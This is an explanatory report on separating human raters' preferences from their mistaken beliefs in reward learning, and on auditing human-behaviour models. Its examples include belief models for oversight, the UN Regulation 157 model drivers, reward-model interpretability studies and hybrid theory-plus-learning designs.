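Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best. If neither the cost nor the gain were known, countless combinations would explain the person's choices equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit fails in most real cases and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. By that measure, the estimate of 94.7 was close to 100, yet it reversed the advice.

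A developer can therefore gain a lot from limiting the candidate rewards, for instance by capping the stakes or fixing some values from other evidence, provided the true reward stays within the limits. Hong and colleagues also warn that some new environments will amplify even a small difference between the inferred reward and the true one.

### What the rater believes the AI did

Impatience is one reason people's choices don't match what they want. In oversight, a more common reason may be that raters misunderstand what they are rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knew that these raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval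 would be good evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp it.

Lang and Forré build this idea into a human belief model. It describes everything an AI system does by features, and it records both how strongly each feature is present and how strongly the rater believes it is. The rating depends on the beliefs:

rating = Σ (believed strength of a feature × its value to the rater)

The developer uses the ratings to work out the values, then applies these values to the features that are really present.

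Lang and Forré give an example of computer code with an undetected security flaw. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to a rater and a security flaw is worth −5. She gives a 2 to a valid program with a flaw she doesn't notice. A developer who assumes the rating reflects the actual program will conclude that flaws are worth 0, since valid programs without flaws also get 2. With a belief model, the developer can see that the rater has not yet rated anything she believed to be flawed, so her ratings are compatible with any value for flaws. If she then notices a flaw in another valid program and rates it −3, the value must be −3 − 2 = −5. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no such ambiguity about the value of anything the AI system could do.

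This calculation requires the developer to know which features the rater thinks in terms of and what she believes about every item, which Lang and Forré accept is unrealistic. They relax this requirement by defining when one belief model covers another. A model covers another if, for every set of values in the other model, it has a set of its own that produces the same ratings and the same true worth for all behavior. They prove that if a developer's model is complete and covers the rater's true belief model, any values in it that reproduce her ratings will give the true worth of everything the AI system does, even if the developer doesn't know her actual concepts.

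For instance, a rater may think only of an answer's politeness, while the developer's model has separate features for a polite greeting and a polite ending. The developer's model covers the rater's if her politeness is the sum of those two features. But if every answer she has rated has either both or neither, the developer can't tell from her ratings how to value a greeting alone. This problem wouldn't arise in her own model, which has only one feature. A more detailed model covers more possible raters but needs more varied ratings to be complete.

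Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model) to get a model detailed enough to cover real people. The foundation model's internal activity as it reads a record of what an AI system did would serve as the list of features. They cite research that has found many human concepts in such activity using simple weighted sums, the kind of translation that covering requires.

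Representing what the rater believes is the harder part. When she lacks information, the developer could give the foundation model only what she saw. When she has the information but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version.

Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiment. In the code example, the security flaw would have to disappear from the model's internal features for the program where the rater missed it, but remain for the one where she noticed it. An instruction may change what the model writes without changing what it represents, and Lang and Forré cite studies in which a model's internal activity indicated that a statement was false while the model output that it was true. If the flaw stays visible internally,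 the developer is again treating her 2 as a verdict on flawed code. An earlier version of the model may also notice different flaws than people do.

Even with a perfect belief model, the rating formula would rest on the normative assumption that all of the rater's mistakes come from false beliefs and none from how she combines her beliefs. If she gives high ratings out of boredom, the calculation will still treat those ratings as evidence of what she values.

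### False beliefs about how the world works

Raters can also see exactly what an AI system plans to do and still be wrong about what will happen next. Skalse and Abate give an example of how badly this can mislead an algorithm. A person on a grid believes the ground is slippery and that a move right is equally likely to take her straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose she loses 1 by going straight right and gains 2 by going either diagonal. On average she expects (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so she moves right. But if the ground is firm, she will go straight right and lose 1. An algorithm that assumes she knows the ground is firm will infer that she likes going right.

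Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs affect real feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University, to help plan a route for an elf who wants a cookie and must avoid holes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and the edges safe, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf walk, so participants could not correct their beliefs from experience.

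Participants then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points to correct a route, and placing obstacles to make the elf plan again. Shaheen and colleagues measured how closely the results resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

The instructions shifted feedback by roughly one standard deviation, with no significant difference among the three kinds. Participants also estimated how likely the elf was to slip on a route near the edge. Changes in this estimate accounted for a little over half of the shift in feedback when the map showed grass and about a third when it showed ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single five-point question didn't capture, or participants' wish to comply with the instructions.

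Because the instructions were assigned at random, the overall shift is strong evidence that beliefs about the environment can change feedback even when the goal stays the same. An algorithm that ignored this would infer that people told about slippery ground liked long detours. Shaheen and colleagues didn't fit a reward to the feedback, so the study doesn't show how large that error would be. They also used blunt instructions in a simple game, and real misconceptions may be subtler.

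The result limits what developers can gain by combining kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026) describes a method that combines them using an explicit formula for how each kind depends on the reward. It recovered rewards more accurately, though only in simulation with synthetic feedback. If the same false belief affects comparisons, corrections and interventions, agreement among them is not evidence that the inferred reward is right. Beliefs also change as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on people's limitations assumed a fixed policy, which doesn't fit a rater who gradually learns that long answers are no more reliable than short ones.

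Developers can collect separate evidence about people's beliefs by asking them which of two imagined sequences of events is more plausible. *RENEW* (2026) distinguishes this question from asking which sequence they prefer. Someone who wants a robot to reach its goal quickly might prefer a sequence in which it passes through a wall, but would reject it as implausible. *RENEW* uses the plausibility judgments to correct a program's model of the world.

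A developer could question the rater who likes long answers in the same way, by asking her, after she picks the padded answer, which of the two is more likely to be correct. If she names the padded one, though the two are equally correct, at least part of the 0.5 is probably a mistake. If she says they are equally good and she enjoys the detail, the 0.5 is probably a taste. Both conclusions assume that she can report her own beliefs and isn't calling an answer correct merely because she liked it.

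## What an auditor can check

Every method of separating a rater's wants from her mistakes rests on an assumption that her choices alone cannot test. People outside the company that built the model, such as a regulator or a business that uses the chatbot, may want to find that assumption and dispute it. Auditability is how far they can do so, and four questions test it:

- Can an outsider state what the model assumes about people?
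- Can they derive a prediction that would refute the model if it turned out to be wrong?
- Can they change one assumption and see the effect?
- Can they trace a wrong prediction to a cause?

The rater's equation, σ(a·Δq + b·Δℓ), does well on all four. It assumes that every extra hundred words counts the same, however long the answer already is. With b at 0.5, it predicts that she will pick an answer with 1,000 words of padding over an equally correct one without the padding 99% of the time, and a few dozen test pairs could refute that. To see how much length matters, an auditor can set b to zero and recompute every prediction. If a prediction fails, the error must be in the quality scores, the two weights or the form of the equation, though it is harder to locate when a and b can't be estimated separately from the data.

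A model can be auditable without being accurate, since an auditor can check a wrong equation as easily as a correct one. The instruction "act frustrated" is easy to read but gives an auditor no definite prediction to check. Open weights don't make a model auditable if nobody knows which of them, if any, hold its assumptions about people.

### A model driver in the approval rules for cars

The clearest case of an auditable human-response model in official use is in road safety. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on highways at up to 130 km/h. The March 2023 version from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) prohibits these systems from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Regulators therefore need a way to decide which collisions are preventable.

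Annex 3 of the regulation provides two models of a "competent and careful" human driver for judging whether a collision is preventable. An assessor simulates a dangerous situation with one of these models driving. If the model avoids the collision, it counts as preventable, and the automated vehicle is expected to avoid it too. If the model crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, although automated vehicles are expected to avoid some of these as well.

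The models do not settle every case. The regulation says that they "may be taken as guidance", and it has a separate binding rule for cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and, when that car's front tire is 0.3 meters over the lane marking,

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

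where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. Time to collision is the gap divided by that difference. If the automated vehicle is doing 30 m/s and the other car 20 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 meters.

In a cut-in, the first model driver reacts as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its own lane.
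2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and it never steers.

At the same two speeds, the gap shrinks by 11.5 meters during the 1.15 seconds of delay and by about 9.5 more while the model driver brakes. A cut-in is therefore preventable if the gap is more than about 21 meters when the other car leaves the middle of its lane. An auditor who thinks a careful driver would judge the risk in 0.2 seconds can change that number, which lowers the limit to 19 meters.

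The second model driver, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. It first checks whether the other car is drifting towards its path quickly enough for the two to meet. It then computes two danger scores between 0 and 1 from the gap and the speeds. The proactive score, PFS, rises when the gap is too small for comfortable braking if the other car stops hard. The critical score, CFS, rises when a collision is close. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the model driver aims for this deceleration, in m/s²:

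- 4 × PFS, if CFS is zero
- 4 + 2 × CFS, if CFS is above zero

It therefore brakes gently at first and never harder than 6 m/s².

Mattas and colleagues, who designed this model, compared it with three others in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). They argued that defensive drivers slow down early to avoid emergencies, and that the models then in the regulation did not represent this behavior. Using real traffic data, they found that their model was the best of the four at classifying situations as preventable or unpreventable. The proposal to amend the regulation included their model.

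### The model drivers in real near-crashes

That traffic data came from everyday driving, which contains few emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both model drivers on near-crashes instead. The near-crashes came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving for up to three years each. The final sample was 38 cut-ins in which the volunteer had to brake suddenly. It excluded drivers who were distracted or who steered to avoid a crash, because the model drivers are meant to be attentive and can only brake.

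The researchers reconstructed each event from video. They then removed the volunteer's braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed, and let each model driver decide when to brake. The other car always followed its original path. When the volunteer's car never braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The table shows the results for the model drivers.

| Compared with the real driver | First model | Second model |
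|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked, without a crash | 4 | 0 |

When the first model driver braked, it braked a median of half a second later than the real driver. It crashed in three events, or 13% of those in which doing nothing would have led to a crash. The second model driver braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver, and more than two seconds earlier in five events. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

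Olleja and colleagues could trace the three crashes to a cause, because the model's rules are explicit. In all three, the other car moved sideways fast. The first model driver's delay is the same however urgent the situation is, but research on rear-end emergencies has found that people's response times depend on urgency. In a 3.5-meter lane, a car 1.8 meters wide touches the marking after drifting 0.85 meters from the center. By the time the first model driver can start to brake, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s is 0.1 meters over the line, and one drifting at 1.5 m/s is 1.25 meters over.

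The second model also lacks a measure of urgency, but this makes it brake too soon. Suppose its driver is doing 30 m/s, and a car 100 meters ahead in the next lane is doing 20 m/s. The other car is drifting toward the driver's lane at 0.2 m/s, with 1.7 meters between their paths. The paths would meet in 8.5 seconds, before the driver had passed the other car, so the sideways check finds a risk. The PFS formula gives about 0.26, and the model driver brakes at roughly 1 m/s². The first model driver would not brake until the gap had closed to 20 meters. Most people would probably wait to see whether the other car was changing lanes.

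Errors in the two models shift the approval standard in opposite directions. A model driver that brakes late will crash in situations where human drivers would not, so an automated vehicle can crash there too and still meet the standard. A model driver that brakes at every drift may avoid crashes that no human driver could, and a vehicle built to match it might annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind it.

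The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model because the sample contains only near-crashes, which guarantees the real drivers a perfect record. But only three of the 685 original events were crashes, so excluding them probably explains little of the difference. The volunteers were younger than American drivers in general, and inexperienced drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly, which makes the first model's lateness more striking. The study's 38 cut-ins are good evidence that both models' timing is wrong, but they give only a rough estimate of how often the first would crash.

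Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement before regulations include them. They recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other car enters the driver's path, and testing models on crashes and near-crashes as well as everyday traffic. They leave open whether regulations should include models of human drivers at all.

Three researchers at two universities could refute an official standard because its rules and numbers were public and open-source versions of both models were available. But they found no test of either model on crashes or near-crashes published before their own, so UNECE had adopted the regulation in 2021 without published results from the most important check. They also point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the first model's parameter values.

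Newer rules rely less on a shared model. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, which an authority reviews. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, and the guidance would not presume that any one approach is better. They could therefore use better models than those in Annex 3. But unless they publish their models, outsiders can't repeat what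 Olleja and colleagues did.

### Whether people notice errors in a readable model

Someone reading Annex 3 could have noticed that the first model driver's reaction time never changes. Readers often miss such things, even in much simpler models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

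The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features, and the researchers varied only how they presented it. Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one with eight. Some saw the weights, and others saw a black box. Another group had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

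The last two apartments were chosen to make the model err. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its predictions for a one-bedroom apartment with two or three bathrooms were far too high. The cause of the error was on the screen for anyone who could see the weights.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights corrected the model's error less than those who didn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups departed from the model's predictions by similar amounts, but those who saw the weights made larger errors about the real price. People with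 no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than either group.

The results were similar in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than participants shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

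These participants were members of the public who received a small flat fee, and nobody had asked them to audit the model. A professional with a day to work and permission to run the model on invented apartments would probably find the bathroom problem. The experiments are strong evidence against a weaker safeguard, in which a company publishes a readable model and assumes that users will notice its mistakes. They also suggest that reviewers would do better if they wrote down their own prediction first and got a list of the unusual cases.

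### Testing a black box from outside

An auditor can test a black box by changing its input and watching the output. For example, the auditor of a reward model could take 500 answers, add 200 words of repetition to each, and score both versions. If the padding raises every score by 0.8, the model predicts that raters would choose the padded version 69% of the time. The auditor can then ask real raters which version they prefer. Researchers tested Centaur in a similar way by removing the instructions from its input. The method also works on structured models. For example, shuffling students' answers showed that a "forgetting rate" was largely measuring something other than forgetting.

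Such tests can refute a claim about a model's behavior, but they cover only the alterations that someone thought to try. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues avoided this limit for very short answers. They used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions about values, such as what the greatest thing ever is. A token is a word or part of a word.

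Models built for similar purposes ranked the answers differently. They tended to overvalue common words, and their rankings changed with the wording of the question. Some models also gave low scores to words for certain groups of people, possibly as a side effect of being trained to avoid harmful content. A developer who checked only how accurately the models predicted raters' choices could easily miss this. But testing every possible answer becomes impossible as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion two-token answers, and real answers have hundreds of tokens.

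### Reading a reward model from inside

Other researchers have tried to make the inside of a reward model legible. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one design. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In this design, the score of an answer is a weighted sum of its features:

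r = Σ wᵢ·fᵢ

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers could attribute a score to particular features and change what the model rewarded by adjusting the weights. They also report better results than with conventional reward models, so the design didn't require them to give up performance for legibility.

An auditor can change one part of the model and trace a score to its parts, but can read those parts as assumptions about people only if their labels are accurate. Suppose a feature labeled "cites a source" adds 1.2 to an answer's score. The number is exact, but the label is a guess based on examples, and the feature may respond to anything that looks like a citation, including an invented one. To test the label, the auditor has to write answers with real citations, invented ones and none, and see which answers activate the feature.

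*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced a pattern in reward models' scores to the language models they were built from, without labeling any features. Among ten public reward models, those built from Meta's Llama favored words about agency, such as achievement and power, while those built from Google's Gemma favored words about communion, such as love and friendship. The difference remained even when the raters' choices and the training procedure were identical. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to words.

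The study identifies a cause that no audit of the raters' choices could have found, because the cause predates training on those choices. It also shows that a reward model can contain an assumption its builders never chose about what people value. However, the study explains a broad tendency, so an auditor would need other methods to learn why a particular answer scored 3 instead of 2.

### When a readable version is too hard to find

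It may be infeasible to convert an accurate black box into an equally accurate readable model, even when such a model exists. One reason comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data.

Suppose a rater passes an answer if it meets every item on at least one of three checklists. One list might require an answer to be correct and cite a source, and another might require it to be correct, short and polite. The developer doesn't know the lists, but has a record of thousands of answers, each with 50 yes-or-no items and the rater's verdict. The three checklists would be a readable model of the rater.

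An accurate but unreadable model is easy to build. The developer lists all 20,875 groups of one, two or three items and turns each into a rule that a passing answer must have at least one item from the group. The developer then deletes every rule broken by any answer she passed. The model passes an answer if the answer satisfies all the remaining rules. Given enough examples, the model accurately predicts her verdicts on similar answers, because "meets all of list 1, 2 or 3" is equivalent to a set of such rules, one for each way of picking one item from each list. But thousands of rules may remain, and none of them is one of her checklists.

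*Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) proved that finding the short version can be very hard. The proof uses a coloring puzzle, which a map can illustrate. Suppose each item stands for a country, and the rater passes every answer that lacks just one item but fails every answer that lacks two items whose countries share a border. If someone can color the map in red, green and blue so that no neighbors match, three checklists fit this record. The red list contains every item except those of the red countries, and the green and blue lists follow the same pattern. An answer that lacks only a red country's item meets the red list. An answer that lacks the items of two neighbors meets none of the lists, because the neighbors differ in color and every list therefore contains at least one of the missing items.

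Conversely, any three checklists that fit the record yield a coloring of the map. Nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether a large map has such a coloring, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The black box doesn't help, because anyone can build it quickly from the record. A quick way to convert it into three checklists that fit equally well would therefore give a quick way to solve the coloring puzzle.

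The theorem shows that, unless that widespread belief is false, no efficient method works on every record. A particular rater's record may still be easy, and a developer might accept more checklists or slightly lower accuracy.

The difficulty also depends on the developer having only a fixed record. If the developer can ask the rater about new answers, finding one checklist takat most 50 questions. The developer starts with an answer that has every item and removes the items one at a time, putting one back whenever the rater would fail the answer without it. The items that remain are a complete checklist, and more questions of the same kind reveal the other checklists. If the developer asks the black box instead, the lists may be wrong, because answers with so many items removed are unlike those in the record and the black box may mispredict the rater's verdicts on them.

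## Ways to combine structure with learning

Since it may be infeasible to turn a finished black box into a readable model, developers have a reason to build theory in from the start. Take the earlier rule that lowers a customer's patience score with every repeated question and ends the chat at zero, and suppose that the score starts at three. The rule ignores sarcasm, slow replies and everything else in the transcript that a neural network might learn to use. A developer could combine the rule with learning in five ways:

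| Design | What theory fixes | What comes from data | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory as an input | A prediction for every case | When to follow that prediction | The theory already predicts well |
| Pretraining on a theory | Only the starting weights | All the final weights | Human data are scarce |
| Theory fitted by gradient descent | The equations | Constants with stated meanings | Data are plentiful and someone must read the constants |
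| Black box as a reference | The form of a readable model, until a person revises it | The cases that call for revision | The finished model must be auditable |
| Learned correction | One component | Whatever that component misses | Only part of the behavior is well understood |

### Theory as an input

The simplest design gives a learning algorithm both the theory's prediction and the raw facts of each case. For a chat, the algorithm would receive the transcript and the theory's patience score, and it would learn during training when to rely on the score.

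*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition that tested this design on choices between gambles. The organizers released people's choices on 210 problems and scored the entries on 60 new ones. As a baseline, they also published BEAST, the psychological model that Thomas and colleagues later tested. BEAST adds a gamble's estimated average payoff to the average of a few imagined outcomes, some of which are biased, for instance towards the worst case.

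The organizers measured a model's accuracy in equivalent observations, the number of people n whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. Suppose 70% of people would choose gamble A. The share who choose it in a sample of n people estimates that figure with a mean squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/n, which is 0.01 when n is 21. A model that is typically off by ten percentage points has the same error, so its score is 21.

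The winning entry scored 23.7. It used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs included the description of the gambles, 13 psychological features derived from BEAST's assumptions, and BEAST's own prediction. The runner-up, which relied heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning, scored 22.7. The difference was not statistically significant, so the competition doesn't show that learning improved on the theory.

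The competition results are some evidence that theory helped. The only entry without any behavioral theory scored 15.2, came 16th out of 20 and did significantly worse than the winner. But that entry was one team's attempt, with few problems to learn from.

A good theory mattered more than the learning added to it. Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories, both alone and as an input to a random forest, on the 48 test problems in which people knew the odds and got no feedback. BEAST scored 15.2 alone and 16.8 as an input. A version of prospect theory with some randomness scored 7.2 and 7.6, and the priority heuristic, a rule of thumb, scored 0.6 and 3.7. Learning improved every theory, but the others still scored far below BEAST.

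That ranking may not hold everywhere. Three of the organizers had helped develop BEAST, and they fitted it to a wider set of problems than its rivals. Agassi and Plonsky note that large comparisons of theories have produced conflicting results, and that a variant of prospect theory won one in 2022.

Further data strengthened the case for the hybrid. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning model, BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioral models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. In experimental contexts absent from its training, it also predicted better than the simple method of assuming that people would behave as they had in other contexts. Networks trained only on choices had failed at this kind of transfer in the study by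 Thomas and colleagues.

The hybrid is harder to audit than BEAST, the theory it contains. In the competition, the winning hybrid's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, and Plonsky and colleagues suggest using BEAST's mechanisms to explain them. This works when the two models agree, but the hybrid adds something only when they disagree, and then an auditor has to explain the output of a large set of decision trees.

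### Pretraining on a theory's predictions

A theory can also supply training data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles and recorded BEAST's prediction for each. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions, then fine-tuned it on real choices in very small steps so that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST.

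They tested the method on choices13k, the large online dataset, and measured error as mean squared error times 100, as in the earlier comparison of laboratory and online choices. With 1% of the training data, or about a hundred problems, the pretrained network had an error of 1.6, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network. With all of the roughly 10,400 training problems, the errors were 0.945 and 0.947, respectively. Pretraining on the theory substituted for human data when there was little of it, but gave almost no benefit with the full training set.

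The conditions favored pretraining. Bourgin and colleagues drew the problems in choices13k from the synthetic set they used for pretraining, so the network had probably already been trained on the test problems with BEAST's predictions as labels. Gambles are also easy to generate, because a few numbers describe each one. To pretrain a model of customers who quit, the developer would have to write thousands of realistic transcripts in which the agent repeats itself, or get another model to write them.

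Lake and colleagues (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, propose the same two steps for Bayesian models of thought, which predict behavior by averaging over many hypotheses that a person might hold. Fine-tuning on human behavior continues until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Averaging over so many hypotheses is slow, so a network that imitates the result may also need less computation.

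Pretraining leaves no permanent trace of the theory that an auditor could read, because fine-tuning can change every weight and no part of the final network has to correspond to anything in the theory. This also limits the damage from a bad theory, since enough human data will override it.

### Choices described in words

A theory can be used as an input or for pretraining only if it can handle the material. BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, whereas oversight tools mostly deal with text. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) tested models on 1,000 pairs of lotteries described in words, without numbers. One option, for example, "cannot offer any surprisingly high rewards". About 31 people chose between the lotteries in each pair, and the models had to predict the share who chose the first.

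| Method | Error on 100 new pairs (× 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the worded lotteries | 1.21 |
| The same, with extra training on people's choices between numerical lotteries | 1.10 |
| The same, with extra training on 20,000 numerical lotteries labeled by BEAST | 1.23 |
| Regression on BEAST-style features that a language model inferred from the text | 3.95 |

Real choices between numerical lotteries helped a little, but choices simulated by BEAST did not. The features had the largest error of any method in the table, typically 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the plain fine-tuned model. The theory was still an advantage on numerical lotteries, where BEAST-GB had an error of 0.94, compared with 1.04 for a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

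The regression received only the language model's judgments, such as which lottery had the better worst case, and not the text, whereas BEAST-GB receives its psychological features in addition to the full description of the gambles. The experiment therefore shows that BEAST's features cannot replace the text, but it does not test whether they would help a model that also receives it. Many of the descriptions also stressed a lottery's advantages or drawbacks, and BEAST has no term for the effect of such wording. Marantz and Plonsky caution that a different theory might do better.

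A reward model has the same difficulty, since raters compare texts and no established theory predicts their choices from the words.

### Fitting a theory by gradient descent

A developer can also keep the whole theory and take only the training method, gradient descent, from neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect the error, then changes all the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

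Many psychological models don't allow this. Thomas and colleagues describe BEAST as simulating 4,000 agents with six properties, such as how many outcomes each agent imagines. Its developers set the range of each property by grid search, which means trying combinations of values. Ten candidate values for each of the six ranges make a million combinations.

The patience rule shows why gradient descent fails on such models. If each repeated question costs 1 point, the customer leaves after the third. If it costs 1.1 points, she still leaves after the third, so a small change has no effect on the error and gives the algorithm no direction to follow. The developer can replace the cutoff with a smooth curve:

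P(quit) = σ(2 × (cost × repeats − 3))

After two repeated questions, the probability of quitting is now 12% if the cost is 1 and 17% if it is 1.1. The algorithm can therefore use the data to determine whether to raise or lower the cost.

In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky (2024) rewrote BEAST as a differentiable function, meaning one with a well-defined rate of change. The new version's parameters kept their psychological meanings. On the largest public dataset of choices between gambles, the new version predicted better than the original and about as well as deep neural networks.

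This result is encouraging for anyone who needs an auditable model, because every component of the fitted model is labeled. But the model is still structured, so it can't represent effects its equations leave out, and a better fitting method doesn't make its parameters identifiable.

### A black box as a reference

A black box can help improve a readable model without becoming part of it. When a readable model mispredicts a choice, the developer can't tell at first whether the theory missed a pattern or the person acted on a whim. If a good black box predicted the same choice correctly, the theory probably missed a pattern. In scientific regret minimization, the developer therefore lists the choices that the black box predicted much better than the readable model, looks for what they have in common, and revises the theory.

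The team that built Centaur tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product as good or bad, and the experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The team gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain how people chose. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the best expert. The team turned this into equations and compared it with other models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

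AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) + 2 × (total of the penalties −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each choice a person made. A lower AIC is better. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so it is worth including only if it lowers the sum of −ln p over all choices by more than 1.

DeepSeek-R1's strategy beat the three strategies from the original study but still fit the choices much worse than Centaur, with an AIC of 181.7 compared with 72.5. The researchers then inspected the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest and published six of them. In all six, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings, which a more reliable expert had favored. In one case, the best and worst experts liked product A, while everyone except the best expert liked product B. The strategy predicts B because it had three good ratings to A's two, but the person chose A.

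The researchers concluded that people don't switch strictly from counting ratings to following the best expert. They replaced the switch with a weighted average:

weight of an expert = m × (weight when following the best expert) + (1 − m) × 1

Following the best expert gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The researchers fitted m, a number between 0 and 1, for each person. In the example, A is ahead if m is above 0.8. At lower values, B is ahead by less than before, so a choice of A is less surprising.

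The revised model had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and its equations fit on one line. This is a striking result from inspecting only ten choices. However, those choices came from the same participants whose data the researchers used for the final comparison, so a new group would be a fairer test. The task was also unusually simple. Someone can quickly spot a pattern in eight yes-or-no ratings, but might find nothing in ten pairs of long chatbot answers.

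The method has needed far more data for more complex behavior. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes a project that trained networks on 82.8 million moves in the board game four-in-a-row. Using the networks, researchers found systematic errors in a model of how people plan. They had been unable to detect these errors from the moves alone.

The method also depends on the reference being accurate where the developer uses it. All fourteen models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best language model without such training, but only three did so in unfamiliar experiments. A developer who used one of the other eleven in an unfamiliar experiment might wrongly conclude that the readable model already explained everything it could.

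### When the learned part absorbs the theory

The most direct hybrid adds a learned correction to a structured model:

prediction = f(x; θ) + g(x)

Here x is the situation, f is the theory with its parameters θ, and g is a neural network. In the chat example, f could be θ × repeats, where θ is the effect of each repeated question on the log-odds of quitting. The network g would take the transcript as input and add the effect of everything else.

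The trouble is that g can also do f's job. For any other value θ′,

f(x; θ) + g(x) = f(x; θ′) + [g(x) + f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)]

The expression in brackets is another function of x, so if the network can represent any function, every value of θ fits the data equally well.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and g is −3 for every chat. After two repeated questions, the log-odds of quitting are −1.4, or a 20% chance. But the network can count repeated questions in the transcript. If it learns to output 0.8 × repeats − 3, then θ = 0 gives exactly the same predictions, and a developer who looks up θ will conclude that repetition doesn't bother customers. The predictions remain accurate on chats like those in the data, but the developer loses what the theory was included to provide, which is a readable constant and an equation that still applies when the agent repeats itself more often than any agent on record.

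*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti et al., 2024) traces the identifiability problem to the neural network, the flexible part of the model. An equation with a fixed form may be identifiable by itself, but the network can dominate it during training because both contribute to the same prediction.

### Remedies for absorption

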